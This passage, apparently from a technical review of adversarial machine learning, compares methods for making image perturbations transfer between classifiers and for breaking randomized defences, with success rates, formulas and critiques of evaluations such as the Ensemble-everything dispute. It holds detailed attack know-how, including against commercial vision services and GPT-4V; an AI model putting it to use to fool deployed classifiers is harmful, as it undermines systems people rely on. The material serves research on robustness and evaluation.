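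Averaging can also reduce transfer. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) applied the resizing at every step and measured average success on four unseen networks. Success rose from 44.0% to 58.6% with an ordinary ResNet-50 proxy, but fell from 76.0% to 65.7% with an adversarially trained one. They suggest, but have not established, that resizing biases every proxy's gradient somewhat, and that the benefit of averaging outweighs this bias only when the gradient is noisy enough.

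### Choosing a transformation at every step

*Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Learning to Transform, a method in which the distribution of transformations can change during the attack. It uses ten categories of transformation with ten settings each, including rotation, scaling, padding, masking, shifting, shuffling blocks of the image and mixing in other pictures.

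They first checked whether the best operation varies. Using ResNet-18 as the proxy, they tried five operations on five images and counted how many of nine other networks each perturbed image fooled. After one attack step, the best operation depended on the image, with shuffling doing best on a picture of a dog. After two steps, shuffling was no longer best, and cropping followed by scaling fooled six of the nine networks. In a three-step example, the best order was shuffle, rotate, shuffle.

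Five images are a small sample, and one of the 125 possible three-step sequences would perform best even if the differences were due to chance. The test shows that results vary, but not that an attacker could predict the best sequence without access to the targets.

Zhu and colleagues call the sequence of transformations over the whole attack a trajectory. Even with five operations and one per step, a ten-step attack has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, trajectories. Trying them all for every image is impractical, so the attack keeps a probability for each operation and adjusts them as it goes. In reinforcement-learning terms, the probabilities are the policy, drawing a combination of operations is the action, and the proxy's loss on the transformed image is the reward.

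Let p be the list of probabilities and φ a combination of K operations applied one after another. The chance of drawing φ is the product of its operations' probabilities, P(φ). The attack looks for

the p that maximises E_{φ∼p} [ L(f(φ(x′)), y) ]

where x′ is itself the perturbed image that maximises the same average. With p held fixed, this is EOT on the proxy. Learning to Transform also moves p, so it is EOT with a distribution that the attack revises at every step.

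Solving both problems exactly would be too slow, so the attack alternates between them. At each step it:

1. draws n combinations from p (ten by default, with K = 2);
2. averages the n gradients and updates the image with momentum;
3. computes the proxy's loss on the updated image under each combination;
4. changes each operation's probability by

pₖ ← pₖ + ρ · Σᵢ L(f(φᵢ(x′)), y) · ∂P(φᵢ)/∂pₖ

Here ρ is the learning rate. For a pair of different operations, P is the product of two probabilities, so its derivative with respect to either one is the other.

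This example of one update uses invented figures. There are three operations, and the attack draws two pairs of them. Rotate-then-scale gives a loss of 2, and scale-then-shuffle gives a loss of 6. The learning rate is 0.1, ten times the paper's value, to make the change visible.

| | Rotate | Scale | Shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| From rotate-then-scale (loss 2) | 2 × 0.30 = 0.6 | 2 × 0.50 = 1.0 | 0 |
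| From scale-then-shuffle (loss 6) | 0 | 6 × 0.20 = 1.2 | 6 × 0.30 = 1.8 |
| Probability plus 0.1 × total | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Rotation becomes less likely to be chosen because it appeared only in the low-loss pair, so the next step is more likely to use scaling or shuffling.

This is a modest form of reinforcement learning. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* (2025) describes the strategy as trained by policy gradient, but the usual policy-gradient estimate divides each term by P(φ) to correct for likely combinations being sampled more often. Zhu and colleagues' formula omits this division, so it favours combinations that are already likely. The reward is also immediate. Although the paper presents the problem as a search over whole trajectories, the update doesn't account for whether an operation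 now will make a later one more useful.

Earlier attacks trained their selectors in advance. AutoMA uses proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to find a policy for choosing augmentations. AITL trains neural networks to predict a good combination for each image. According to Wang and colleagues, ATTA instead trains a network to imitate the transformation that most damages the perturbation, then makes the perturbation withstand it. Learning to Transform favours views in which the proxy's loss is already high. Its reward does not distinguish between a perturbation that is working well and a transformation that has ruined the picture, since either can produce a high loss.

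### What Learning to Transform achieved

Zhu and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, ten attack steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255. They used each of ten networks in turn as the proxy and tested the perturbed images on all ten. Six of the networks are convolutional (ResNet-18, ResNet-101, ResNeXt-50, DenseNet-121, Inception-v3 and Inception-v4), and four are based partly or wholly on transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin).

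Learning to Transform had the highest average success rate for every proxy, 2.8 to 10.2 percentage points above the next-best method. These averages include the proxy itself, which nearly every attack fools. In the much harder transfer from ResNet-18 to ViT, it succeeded on 63.7% of images, compared with 47.5% for AITL, 31.8% for Admix and 26.2% for scaled copies.

They also computed perturbations on four proxies at once and tested them on commercial services. The success rate on Google's image-labelling service was 86.5%, compared with 79.4% for the best rival. On GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model of the time, it was 96.7%, compared with 89.6% for the best rival. The GPT-4V figure needs some caution because a wrong answer does not always come from the perturbation. In the paper's example, the model labelled the unperturbed picture of a bee-eater as a kingfisher.

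### Better choices or more gradients?

Learning to Transform computes ten gradients per step, while the methods it is compared with compute between one and twenty. Zhu and colleagues also ran it with other numbers of copies, which allows a fairer comparison. The figures below are average success rates over the ten networks, with ResNet-18 as the proxy. DEM extends input diversity by using five resized copies, and BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image.

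| Copies per step | Fixed recipe | Success (%) | Learning to Transform with as many copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input diversity | 69.6 | 75.7 |
| 5 | Scaled copies | 66.5 | 87.5 |
| 5 | DEM | 79.6 | 87.5 |
| 15 | Admix | 71.9 | 90.6 |
| 20 | BSR | 83.0 | 91.1 |

Using more gradients helps Learning to Transform, which rises from 75.7% with one copy to 90.0% with ten, but the number of gradients doesn't explain its lead over fixed recipes. With one copy, it does better than Admix with fifteen. Admix still reaches only about 71% when run for 100 steps instead of ten, which takes 1,500 gradients per image. The comparison slightly favours Learning to Transform because it doesn't count the second time the method runs each copy through the proxy, to score it.

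It is less clear that the learning produces the lead. Part of the lead comes from applying two operations to each copy, because with one operation success falls to 82.6%, about the same as BSR. The pool of operations also matters, since removing only the scaling operations lowers success by 23.5 points. To isolate the effect of learning, Zhu and colleagues compared their attack with one that chose operations at random. With attacks crafted on ResNet-18, random choice averaged 52.4% success and the learned version 90.0%.

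Choosing transformations uniformly at random is a weak baseline. It scored slightly lower than momentum with no transformations, which reached 54.3%. The pool contains some drastic operations, such as multiplying pixel values by 1/1024, which turns any photograph almost black. A method could beat uniform sampling just by avoiding these, without finding the best operation for each image and step.

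The one-copy result also casts doubt on how much the learning contributes. An attack with one copy, two operations per copy and ten steps draws only 20 operations, so at least 80 of the 100 in the pool are never tried. The attack can hardly have learned much about which operations work, yet it scored 23 points more than random choice. Some other difference between the two runs probably accounts for most of that gap. Zhu and colleagues say only that the random version chooses a transformation at random in each iteration, so it may have used fewer operations or copies. A cleaner test would freeze the probabilities and keep everything else the same.

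*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested many combinations of older transformations with equal computation, allowing every method one altered copy per step. Ten networks served as proxies and targets. The best combination used random noise, random resizing, small shifts and dropping patches of the perturbation, and it lowered the targets' accuracy to 42.4%. Adding scaled copies to this combination weakened the attack, raising accuracy to 43.1%, and adding Admix raised it to 44.1%.

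Adding more kinds of transformation usually helped in these tests, but scaling and mixing were exceptions. Their benefits in the original papers probably came partly from the extra gradients. Li and colleagues point out that averaging over several copies can improve any such method. DEM does this for input diversity, and in Zhu and colleagues' tests it beat Admix with a third as many gradients.

### Random sampling around the proxy

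*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a successor to Learning to Transform, samples transformations at random instead of choosing them. It treats the target as one of many models in the neighbourhood of the proxy. Its attack, OPS, samples these neighbours by transforming the proxy's input, giving f(op(x)), or by adding random noise δ to it, giving f(x + δ). The proxy's weights do not change.

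The theory behind this is loose. Guo and colleagues define the distance between two models as the difference between their average losses, so two networks that make mistakes on different images can be at distance zero. OPS chains together one to four operations, mostly ordinary data augmentation plus scaling and random resizing, and samples noise of up to three times the perturbation budget. The noise is used only to compute gradients, and the final perturbation stays within the budget. At each step, OPS averages the gradients from every pairing of the sampled operations and noise patterns, together with the gradient from the unaltered image. With five of each, it averages 26 gradients.

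They compared OPS with Learning to Transform using ResNet-18 as the proxy, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps:

| | Gradients per image | ResNet-101 (%) | ViT (%) | Swin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to Transform | 100 | 88.6 | 51.6 | 79.9 |
| OPS, 5 operations × 5 noise patterns | 260 | 88.8 | 58.7 | 82.1 |
| OPS, 10 × 10 | 1,010 | 94.8 | 71.2 | 89.9 |
| OPS, 30 × 30 | 9,010 | 97.1 | 76.3 | 93.6 |

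Random sampling from a milder pool therefore matches or beats learned selection, though it uses at least 2.6 times as many gradients. Zhu and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much the extra gradients help. Increasing the copies per step from ten to 26 raised success on ViT by 4.4 points, while the smallest version of OPS leads by 7.1. The comparison is inexact because the two papers report different success rates for Learning to Transform on ViT, 63.7% and 51.6%. Returns also diminish, as going from 1,010 gradients to 9,010 adds only 5.1 points on ViT.

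Guo and colleagues also plotted success on ViT against running time. Input diversity and DEM did better than OPS for the time they take. Their explanation is that most operations are less effective than random resizing, and a small random sample may not include it. Random resizing, which dates from 2018, is therefore still a good choice when computation is limited. OPS does better only when the attacker can compute many more gradients.

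In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) average the proxy's loss at each step over four random combinations of resizing, interpolation and cropping, drawn from a fixed distribution, and call this EOT. They adjust the compressed code from which an image generator's decoder rebuilds the picture, rather than the pixels themselves. From ResNet-50 to ViT, the attack succeeded on 71.3% of images, against 49.5% for the best of seven rivals. The attack enforces the 16/255 budget through a penalty, so some pixels can exceed it. It also differs from its rivals in what it optimises, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

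## EOT against defences that use randomness

Some defences randomly transform their input, for example by adding noise to every image before classifying it. The target then computes a slightly different function on each run, so a step along the gradient from one run may have little effect on the next. This can defeat PGD without making the model much harder to fool, a problem called gradient masking. According to Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed EOT as the remedy in 2018, and it became the standard way to test such defences.

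The objective is the same as for the turtle, except that the defender now sets the distribution. At each step the attacker runs the defence K times and averages the gradients. The typical error in this average is proportional to 1/√K. Suppose a pixel's gradient averages 1, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 4. A single run gives the right sign only 60% of the time, the average of 16 runs 84% of the time, and the average of 100 runs more than 99% of the time.

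Attacks that account for the randomness can be far stronger. For example, the BaRT defence applies a random series of blurs, noise and colour shifts. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) tested it on a vision transformer. Robust accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under attack, was 31.2% when PGD left out the defence and 7.3% when PGD included it and averaged over its randomness. Averaging does not explain the whole drop, because the first attack did not model the blurs and colour shifts.

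### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) combined randomness with an unusual way of pooling predictions. They tested their defence on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. The defence shrinks each 32-pixel-wide image to widths of 16, 8 and 4 pixels, enlarges the copies back to full size and stacks them with the original. It adds random noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly alters its contrast and colour. A network trained on such stacks classifies all four versions together. The small, constant movements of the human eye inspired the defence.

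Fort and Lakshminarayanan also noticed that an attack on a network's final prediction has little effect on its earlier layers. If a perturbation makes the network label a dog as a car, simple classifiers attached to the intermediate layers still mostly label it as a dog. They therefore attached a classifier to each layer and combined the predictions, a method they call a self-ensemble.

With a plain average, an attacker could win by pushing a single layer's score for the wrong label very high. The CrossMax pooling rule limits this. It subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores, then does the same for each label across the predictors. A label's final score is the median of its resulting values, or the third-highest value in a self-ensemble. The example below uses invented scores for a picture of a cat.

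| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Predictor 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Predictor 3, which the attacker has fooled | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Mean | 3.7 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| CrossMax (median version) | 0 | −1 | −4 |

The mean gives "car" and CrossMax gives "cat". But CrossMax also makes the gradient less informative. The car score of −4 comes entirely from predictor 1, and tiny changes in the other two predictors would not change it, so its gradient contains no information about how to influence them. A few steps later, a different predictor may determine the score. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this switching, but it could make a gradient attack fail even if the ensemble were easy to fool.

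They tested the defence with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, in a version that averages gradients for randomised models. Against perturbations of up to 8/255, a combination of three self-ensembles reached 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. The best models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reached 74% and 43%, both with adversarial training. Light adversarial training raised the new defence to 78% and 51%. The CIFAR-10 results come from only 128 images, so their standard error is about four percentage points.

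Another reason for Fort and Lakshminarayanan's confidence was that perturbations computed against their models often looked to people like the attack's target class rather than noise. They hypothesised that a model with this property would also be robust.

### A disputed evaluation

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, argued that the defence mainly hid its gradients. Their attack has three parts:

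1. replace CrossMax with a plain mean, so that every predictor contributes to the gradient;
2. average the gradient over as many as 100 random draws at each step;
3. test the finished image on the real defence, with CrossMax back in place.

This is a transfer attack whose proxy is a modified copy of the target, so the attacker needs white-box access to build it.

The first version of the paper reported robust accuracy close to zero. Fort could not reproduce this, and found out why after examining the code. As Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explains, the attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Each round stayed within 8/255 of its starting image, but that image was the previous round's output instead of the original. If xᵣ is the image after r rounds, the code enforced

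‖xᵣ₊₁ − xᵣ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 instead of ‖xᵣ₊₁ − x₀‖∞ ≤ 8/255

The perturbation could therefore grow by 8/255 every round. Fort measured about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and 20 rounds allowed up to 160/255. Jie Zhang, the first author, agreed with this diagnosis by email on 10 December 2024. Two days later Florian Tramèr, the senior author, publicly called it "an unfortunate mistake".

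Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues corrected the attack, acknowledged the error in a revised paper and thanked Fort. With the budget properly enforced, the attack was weaker but still did much better than AutoAttack:

| Robust accuracy (%) with a budget of 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the original paper's best model without adversarial training | 72 | 48 |
| AutoAttack on the version that Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues tested | 62 | 48 |
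| Their corrected attack on that version | about 11 | about 14 |
| Fort's own attack on a stronger version | not reported | over 20 |

Fort objected that the evaluation used a weak demonstration model from a public notebook. The last row of the table gives his preliminary result for a self-ensemble built on all 54 layers of a ResNet-152. He concluded that the defence has some weaknesses but keeps "non-trivial" robustness.

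The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Fort gives no exact figure, but a little over 20% would be less than half of the 48% first reported. Any such figure is only an upper limit on robustness, because a better attack might succeed on more images. The corrected results are strong evidence that AutoAttack greatly overestimated the defence's robustness. They don't show how robust the stronger version is, because the two attacks targeted different models.

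Fort also questioned whether every successful attack should count. In a lecture at the Swiss university EPFL in November 2024, he showed the audience two images that his attack had perturbed within the 8/255 budget, and asked them to choose from a short list of labels. Most people agreed with the model that a house was a road and that the sea was a mountain. If this happened often, it would undermine the benchmark, which assumes that such small changes never alter the right answer. But two selected images can't show how often it happens, and a short list makes it easier to agree with the model.

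Averaging over random draws was only part of what broke the defence, since AutoAttack had already done some averaging. Jordan tested the pooling rule separately in *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*. Perturbations computed on an ordinary ensemble reduced the robust accuracy of the corresponding CrossMax ensemble from about 77% to about 2%. More samples would not fix this kind of gradient masking, because the gradient through CrossMax can be uninformative on every draw.

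### Attacking the average, testing on one draw

Diffusion purification depends even more heavily on randomness. A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to remove noise. The defence adds random noise to the incoming image, uses the diffusion model to remove it, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. (An attacker can also use a purifier as a proxy, but here it protects the target.)

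Liu and Wei argue that EOT against such a defence is really a transfer attack. Write f_ξ for the purifier with random draw ξ, and g for the classifier. An attacker who uses a single draw ξ′ computes the first expression below, but the test uses the second:

attack: ∇ₓL(g(f_ξ′(x)), y)

test: g(f_ξ(x))

Since ξ′ and ξ are independent draws, the attacker is computing the perturbation on one model and testing it on another. EOT averages over many draws:

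E_ξ′ [ ∇ₓL(g(f_ξ′(x)), y) ] = ∇ₓ E_ξ′ [ L(g(f_ξ′(x)), y) ] ≈ ∇ₓ L(E_ξ′[ g(f_ξ′(x)) ], y)

The last expression is the gradient for an ensemble of all the purifiers. On this view, the attacker optimises against the average of the ensemble and then faces one of its members, chosen at random.

The final step is an approximation, as Liu and Wei acknowledge, because it moves the average inside the loss. If the correct label has a probability of 0.9 on one draw and 0.1 on another, the average cross-entropy loss is 1.20, but the loss at the average probability is 0.69. The argument doesn't depend on this step, since an attack on the average loss also has to work for draws the attacker hasn't seen.

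The draws differ a great deal. Liu and Wei purified the same image with different noise, and the resulting changes had an average correlation of only 0.22. When they fixed the noise and varied the image slightly, the correlation was 0.93.

They then took the perturbation that PGD finds when it knows the exact draw used in the test, and measured how closely other perturbations matched it. A perturbation computed on a different draw had an average correlation of 0.08 with it. EOT with 15 samples per step raised this to 0.17, still far from a perfect match of 1. Robust accuracy followed the same pattern:

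| Robust accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | ImageNet, budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Computed on one fixed draw, tested on another | 77.4 | 66.3 |
| New draw on every run, without averaging | 71.9 | 63.7 |
| New draws, with EOT | 59.3 | 59.0 |
| Same fixed draw for attack and test | 23.7 | 29.5 |

The CIFAR-10 attacks used full gradients through the purifier. Computing these gradients would have taken too long on ImageNet, so there Liu and Wei used BPDA, which substitutes a simple approximation for a step that is hard to differentiate.

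They conclude that the fixed-draw figure is the purifier's genuine robustness and that the rest is gradient masking:

robustness with random draws = robustness on a fixed draw + remainder due to randomness

On CIFAR-10, EOT removes 12.6 of the 48.2 points in that remainder. On ImageNet it removes 4.7 of 34.2.

More samples would probably help, but only up to a point. Suppose the gradients from different draws all have the same length, and any two have a cosine of ρ. The average of K of them then has the following cosine with the gradient from a new draw:

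ρ / √( (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K )

With ρ at 0.08, this gives 0.22 for 15 samples, 0.27 for 100, and at most √ρ, about 0.29, for any number. This is a rough guide, because Liu and Wei compared finished perturbations instead of single gradients, and their figure for 15 samples was lower. Still, it shows why averaging can't match the fixed-draw attack, because much of what makes that attack effective is specific to one draw.

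Whether the remainder is an illusion depends on what the attacker can know. An attacker who can't predict the noise should raise the average loss over new draws, which is the EOT objective. If the defence keeps its noise secret and draws it afresh each time, the 23.7% figure applies to an attacker with information that nobody outside the system has. The figure becomes relevant if the random seed is fixed or predictable. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly also has a better chance of success than the one-draw test suggests, because every attempt brings a new draw and one success may be enough.

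A stronger attack could also lower the robust accuracies measured with EOT. Liu and Wei ran each EOT experiment only once because of the computation required, using 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 200 from ImageNet. They measured a robust accuracy of 59.3% on CIFAR-10 for DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, but cite an earlier evaluation that used EOT with full gradients and found only 46.8%. The original DiffPure paper had reported 70.6%.

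The difference between draws may also explain a discrepancy in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's results. On CIFAR-100, their best model without adversarial training classified 37.3% of images correctly after AutoAttack's two attacks, yet they reported a robust accuracy of 48.2%. They describe robust accuracy as the model's accuracy when it classifies the attacked images again. Some images that fooled the model during the attack probably did not fool it on a new draw.

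### How many samples are enough

Guesmi and Shafique measured the effect of sample size on their defence, DRIFT. DRIFT passes each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random, and then to an ordinary classifier. They trained the filters so that the gradients through them point in different directions, which should stop a perturbation computed through one filter from working on the others. A vision transformer had a robust accuracy of at least 71% against perturbations transferred between filters.

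They then attacked this model using PGD with EOT, drawing 5, 10 or 20 samples at each step:

| Robust accuracy (%) | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 | Drop from 5 to 10 | Drop from 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 1/255 | 82.0 | 77.2 | 76.1 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| Budget 2/255 | 74.6 | 64.5 | 60.8 | 10.1 | 3.7 |
| Budget 4/255 | 57.6 | 44.4 | 38.6 | 13.2 | 5.8 |
| Budget 8/255 | 37.5 | 24.8 | 18.5 | 12.7 | 6.3 |

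More samples made the attack stronger at every budget. The gains partly level off at 1/255, where the second doubling of samples adds only about a percentage point. At 8/255, the second doubling still adds half as much as the first. The smallest differences may not be meaningful, since the 82.0% in the first row is higher than the 80.5% accuracy that Guesmi and Shafique report for the same model on unperturbed images.

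Their headline results for adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, used only five samples. With a budget of 4/255, they report 56.7% accuracy for this model under PGD with EOT, but the table suggests that 20 samples would bring it below 40%. Adding BPDA raises the reported accuracy to 64.2% because it weakens the attack. The filters are differentiable, so replacing their true gradients with an approximation only discards information.

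Making the filters' gradients point in different directions offers limited protection when there are so few filters. Even if four gradients of equal length were at right angles to one another, their average would have a cosine of ½ with each. By the linear formula of Demontis and colleagues, a perturbation along that average would raise the loss on each filter by half the maximum possible for that filter.

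An attacker with full access could get the exact average gradient by computing one gradient through each of the four filters instead of sampling them. This takes less computation than five random samples, which cover only about three different filters on average. The same method doesn't work against a diffusion purifier, because the purifier draws new noise for every pixel and there are far too many possible draws to list.

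## Slightly robust classifiers as proxies

The defences in the previous section relied on randomness, which partly hid their gradients. Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool but usually leaves its gradients informative, so an attacker can use it as a proxy. If the attacker also averages over random transformations of the image, the attack is EOT on a robust proxy. This combination has no established name, and "proxy-robust EOT" is only a description.

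Write T for the distribution of transformations and F for a distribution over robust proxies. The attacker's problem is

maximise E_{f∼F} E_{t∼T} [ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ] over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

With a single proxy, the outer average disappears and the problem is ordinary EOT on one robust model. With N proxies and n transformations, each step averages N × n gradients. Some attacks on commercial vision-language models, covered later, average over several proxies.

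The objective does not include the target model, so a perturbation that optimizes it perfectly may still fail to transfer. The argument for the method is that it removes unreliable parts of the proxy's gradient. Averaging over transformations reduces the parts that vary between views, and adversarial training reduces much of what varies when the pixels change slightly. These effects overlap, so their benefits may not be additive.

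### Targeted attacks from a slightly robust ResNet-50

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) showed that the choice of proxy can matter a great deal for targeted attacks, which Liu, Chen and colleagues had found hard to transfer. They used ResNet-50 networks trained to resist perturbations of different sizes. For each network, they perturbed 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each from a different category and assigned a random target label.

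At each of its 300 steps, the attack randomly resized, cropped and sometimes mirrored the image, which amounts to EOT with one sample per step. It also blurred the gradient, which approximates averaging over small shifts of the image, and added momentum. The loss was the target label's score before conversion to a probability.

Springer and colleagues measured the training budget as straight-line distance, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The budget that worked best on convolutional targets was 0.1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour image, that distance moves each value by about 0.07 of a level out of 255. The attack they ran on the proxy could move every value by 16 levels, a distance of about 24, so a "slightly robust" proxy has no real protection against it.

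| Targeted success (%), attack budget 16/255 | Average of eight convolutional networks | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proxy | 43.2 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Training budget 0.1 | 72.6 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| Training budget 1 | 57.4 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

The gains were largest where ordinary proxies did worst. On DenseNet-121, success rose only from 77.9% to 84.0%. On ViT and CLIP, the ordinary proxy almost never produced the chosen label. Although CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labels, a perturbation from a ResNet-50 with a training budget of 1 made it output the chosen label on more than a quarter of the images.

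Changing the proxy also helped more than changing the loss function. With cross-entropy, the ordinary proxy averaged 12.8% on the eight convolutional networks. Switching to the raw-score loss raised this to 43.2%, while keeping cross-entropy and switching to the proxy trained at 0.1 raised it to 53.5%. With cross-entropy, the proxy trained at 1 reached 61.2%. The best training budget therefore depends on the loss as well as the target, and 0.1 is not always best.

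All the proxies in these comparisons received the same random transformations, so the differences come from the proxies, but the comparisons don't measure how much the transformations contributed. Springer and colleagues used only ResNet-50 proxies because they relied on robust networks that other researchers had already trained.

### Why transfer rises and then falls

Springer and colleagues explain the results through features, the patterns in an image to which a network's neurons respond. Small perturbations easily change a fragile feature but barely change a robust one. Ordinary networks use both. Adversarial training makes a network rely more on robust features, and a larger training budget strengthens this effect.

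For a small training budget r, a linear approximation shows where this push comes from:

max over ‖η‖₂ ≤ r of L(f(x + η), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + r · ‖∇ₓL(f(x), y)‖₂

Here η is the perturbation used in training. Adversarial training adds a penalty proportional to the length of the gradient. When r is small, the network can lower the penalty by dropping fragile features that barely improve its accuracy. When r is large, the network also benefits from dropping useful fragile features, including ones that other networks depend on.

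An example with invented numbers shows how this could make transfer rise and then fall. Suppose an ordinary target's gradient has a component of 1 along a robust feature, 2 along a fragile feature that many networks share, and 4 along a quirk of its own. A highly robust target's gradient has only the first component. The table gives the gradients of three proxies and the cosine that determines transfer in the linear formula of Demontis and colleagues. The proxies' quirks differ from the target's.

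| Proxy | Robust feature | Shared fragile feature | Proxy's own quirk | Cosine with ordinary target | Cosine with highly robust target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Slightly robust | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Highly robust | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

The slightly robust proxy works best against the ordinary target, and the highly robust proxy does no better there than the ordinary one. When the target is highly robust, a more robust proxy always works better. Springer and colleagues found both patterns. When they attacked networks trained with a budget of 3, perturbations from ordinary proxies failed to transfer, and success rose substantially as the proxies became more robust.

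They also tested the explanation more directly. They perturbed one image to make its representation in the proxy's last layer before the output resemble that of a second, unrelated image, rather than to produce a particular label. They then checked whether the target network also responded similarly to the two images, as it should if both networks rely on the same features.

They did this for 9,900 pairs of images and measured cosine similarity. On ViT, the average was 0.07 with an ordinary proxy, 0.21 with proxies trained with budgets of 0.25 to 1, and 0.09 with a budget of 5. EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network, showed the same rise and fall, from 0.09 to 0.24 and then to 0.07. The changes on CLIP were smaller, from 0.53 to 0.61 and then to 0.57. These figures are comparable only within one target, because networks already differ in how similarly they respond to unrelated images.

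Feature similarity and targeted success peak at about the same training budgets, which supports the explanation without proving it. Adversarial training also makes gradients smoother, and smoother gradients could improve both measures even if the networks shared no more features than before.

### Random transformations on a robust proxy

Jiang and Chen found that random resizing can weaken an attack that uses an adversarially trained proxy. To test how this depends on the proxy's robustness, they used six ResNet-50 proxies that differed only in their training budget. They ran ten steps of untargeted MI-FGSM on each proxy, with and without resizing, using an attack budget of 16/255 and an ordinary Swin transformer as the target. The training budget limits the change to each colour value, so a budget of 0.5/255 allows a straight-line distance of up to 0.76, which is within the range that Springer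 and colleagues call slightly robust.

| Proxy's training budget | Success without resizing (%) | Success with resizing (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 41.2 | 54.2 | +13.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4 | 82.9 | −5.5 |
| 1/255 | 86.0 | 79.1 | −6.9 |
| 2/255 | 78.4 | 65.9 | −12.5 |
| 4/255 | 62.2 | 51.3 | −10.9 |
| 8/255 | 44.4 | 37.8 | −6.6 |

The slightly robust proxy alone raised success by 47 points, far more than resizing did for the ordinary proxy. Adding resizing to the robust proxy lowered success. Against a second target, ViT, resizing made no clear difference to success at training budgets of 0.5/255 and 1/255, and reduced it at 2/255 and above.

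Jiang and Chen suggest that the benefit of averaging outweighs the distortion from resizing only when the gradient is noisy, and their gradient measurements mostly fit this. They averaged the gradients from 20 resized views of each image and compared the variance of that average with the variance of a single gradient when the pixels change very slightly. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the average had 6% as much variance as the single gradient. For the proxy trained at 0.5/255, it had 3.2 times as much, because the single gradient was already steady and resizing added more variation than averaging could remove. In both cases, the average differed from the original gradient by about that gradient's own length.

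The explanation does not hold for the proxy trained at 8/255. Its gradients are as noisy as an ordinary network's, so averaging should help, but resizing made its results 6.6 points worse. Jiang and Chen acknowledge that their two measurements do not capture what determines the outcome in this case.

The kind of transformation also matters. Another experiment tested resizing and shifting the image separately. With robust proxies, resizing alone lowered average success from 73.5% to 64.0%, while shifting alone lowered it only to 71.4%. With ordinary proxies, resizing raised success from 47.3% to 53.0%, and shifting to 57.1%. Resizing blurs fine detail slightly, which may remove noise from an ordinary network's gradient but distort a robust network's.

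These results are a reason not to add EOT to a robust proxy by default. They do not rule out that the combination helps targeted attacks like those of Springer and colleagues, which ran 30 times as many steps and used different transformations. An attacker whose perturbation must still work when photographed has to include transformations regardless of their effect on transfer.

Attacks can reach high success rates without any transformations. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), plain PGD on a robust Swin transformer fooled four ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time on average. One of the four was an ordinary Swin transformer, which the attack fooled on 95.6% of images. Without it, the average is 72.8%. According to the paper, permissive test conditions like these can exaggerate how well an attack transfers.

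### Matching the proxy to the target

Most of the targets discussed so far had no defence. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks on two ResNet-50 networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. Nine were transfer attacks, including input diversity and Admix, and four used queries. The perturbation budget was 4/255, which is standard for defended ImageNet models but a quarter of the budget in most papers on transfer.

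All but two of the attacks fooled the ordinary network more than 40% of the time, but none fooled the adversarially trained one more than 17% of the time. The transfer attacks did particularly badly. The best of the nine, LGV, which samples many slightly different versions of the proxy's weights, fell from 90.1% to 2.9%. Giving the attacks more steps made little difference.

All these attacks used ordinary proxies. Djilani and colleagues then compared an ordinary WideResNet-101 proxy with a highly robust one of the same architecture. For attacks that use several proxies, they added a robust Swin transformer. Robust proxies raised attack success by an average of 6.4 points against robust targets but lowered it by 35.2 points against an ordinary ResNet-50.

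The second result seems to contradict both Springer and colleagues and Jiang and Chen, partly because Djilani and colleagues chose one of the most robust proxies available, well past the peak of the curve. The attack budget also seems to matter. The table below shows how success changed when a robust proxy replaced an ordinary one. *Defense That Attacks* reports the targets' accuracy, so its figures in the table are the additional drop in accuracy.

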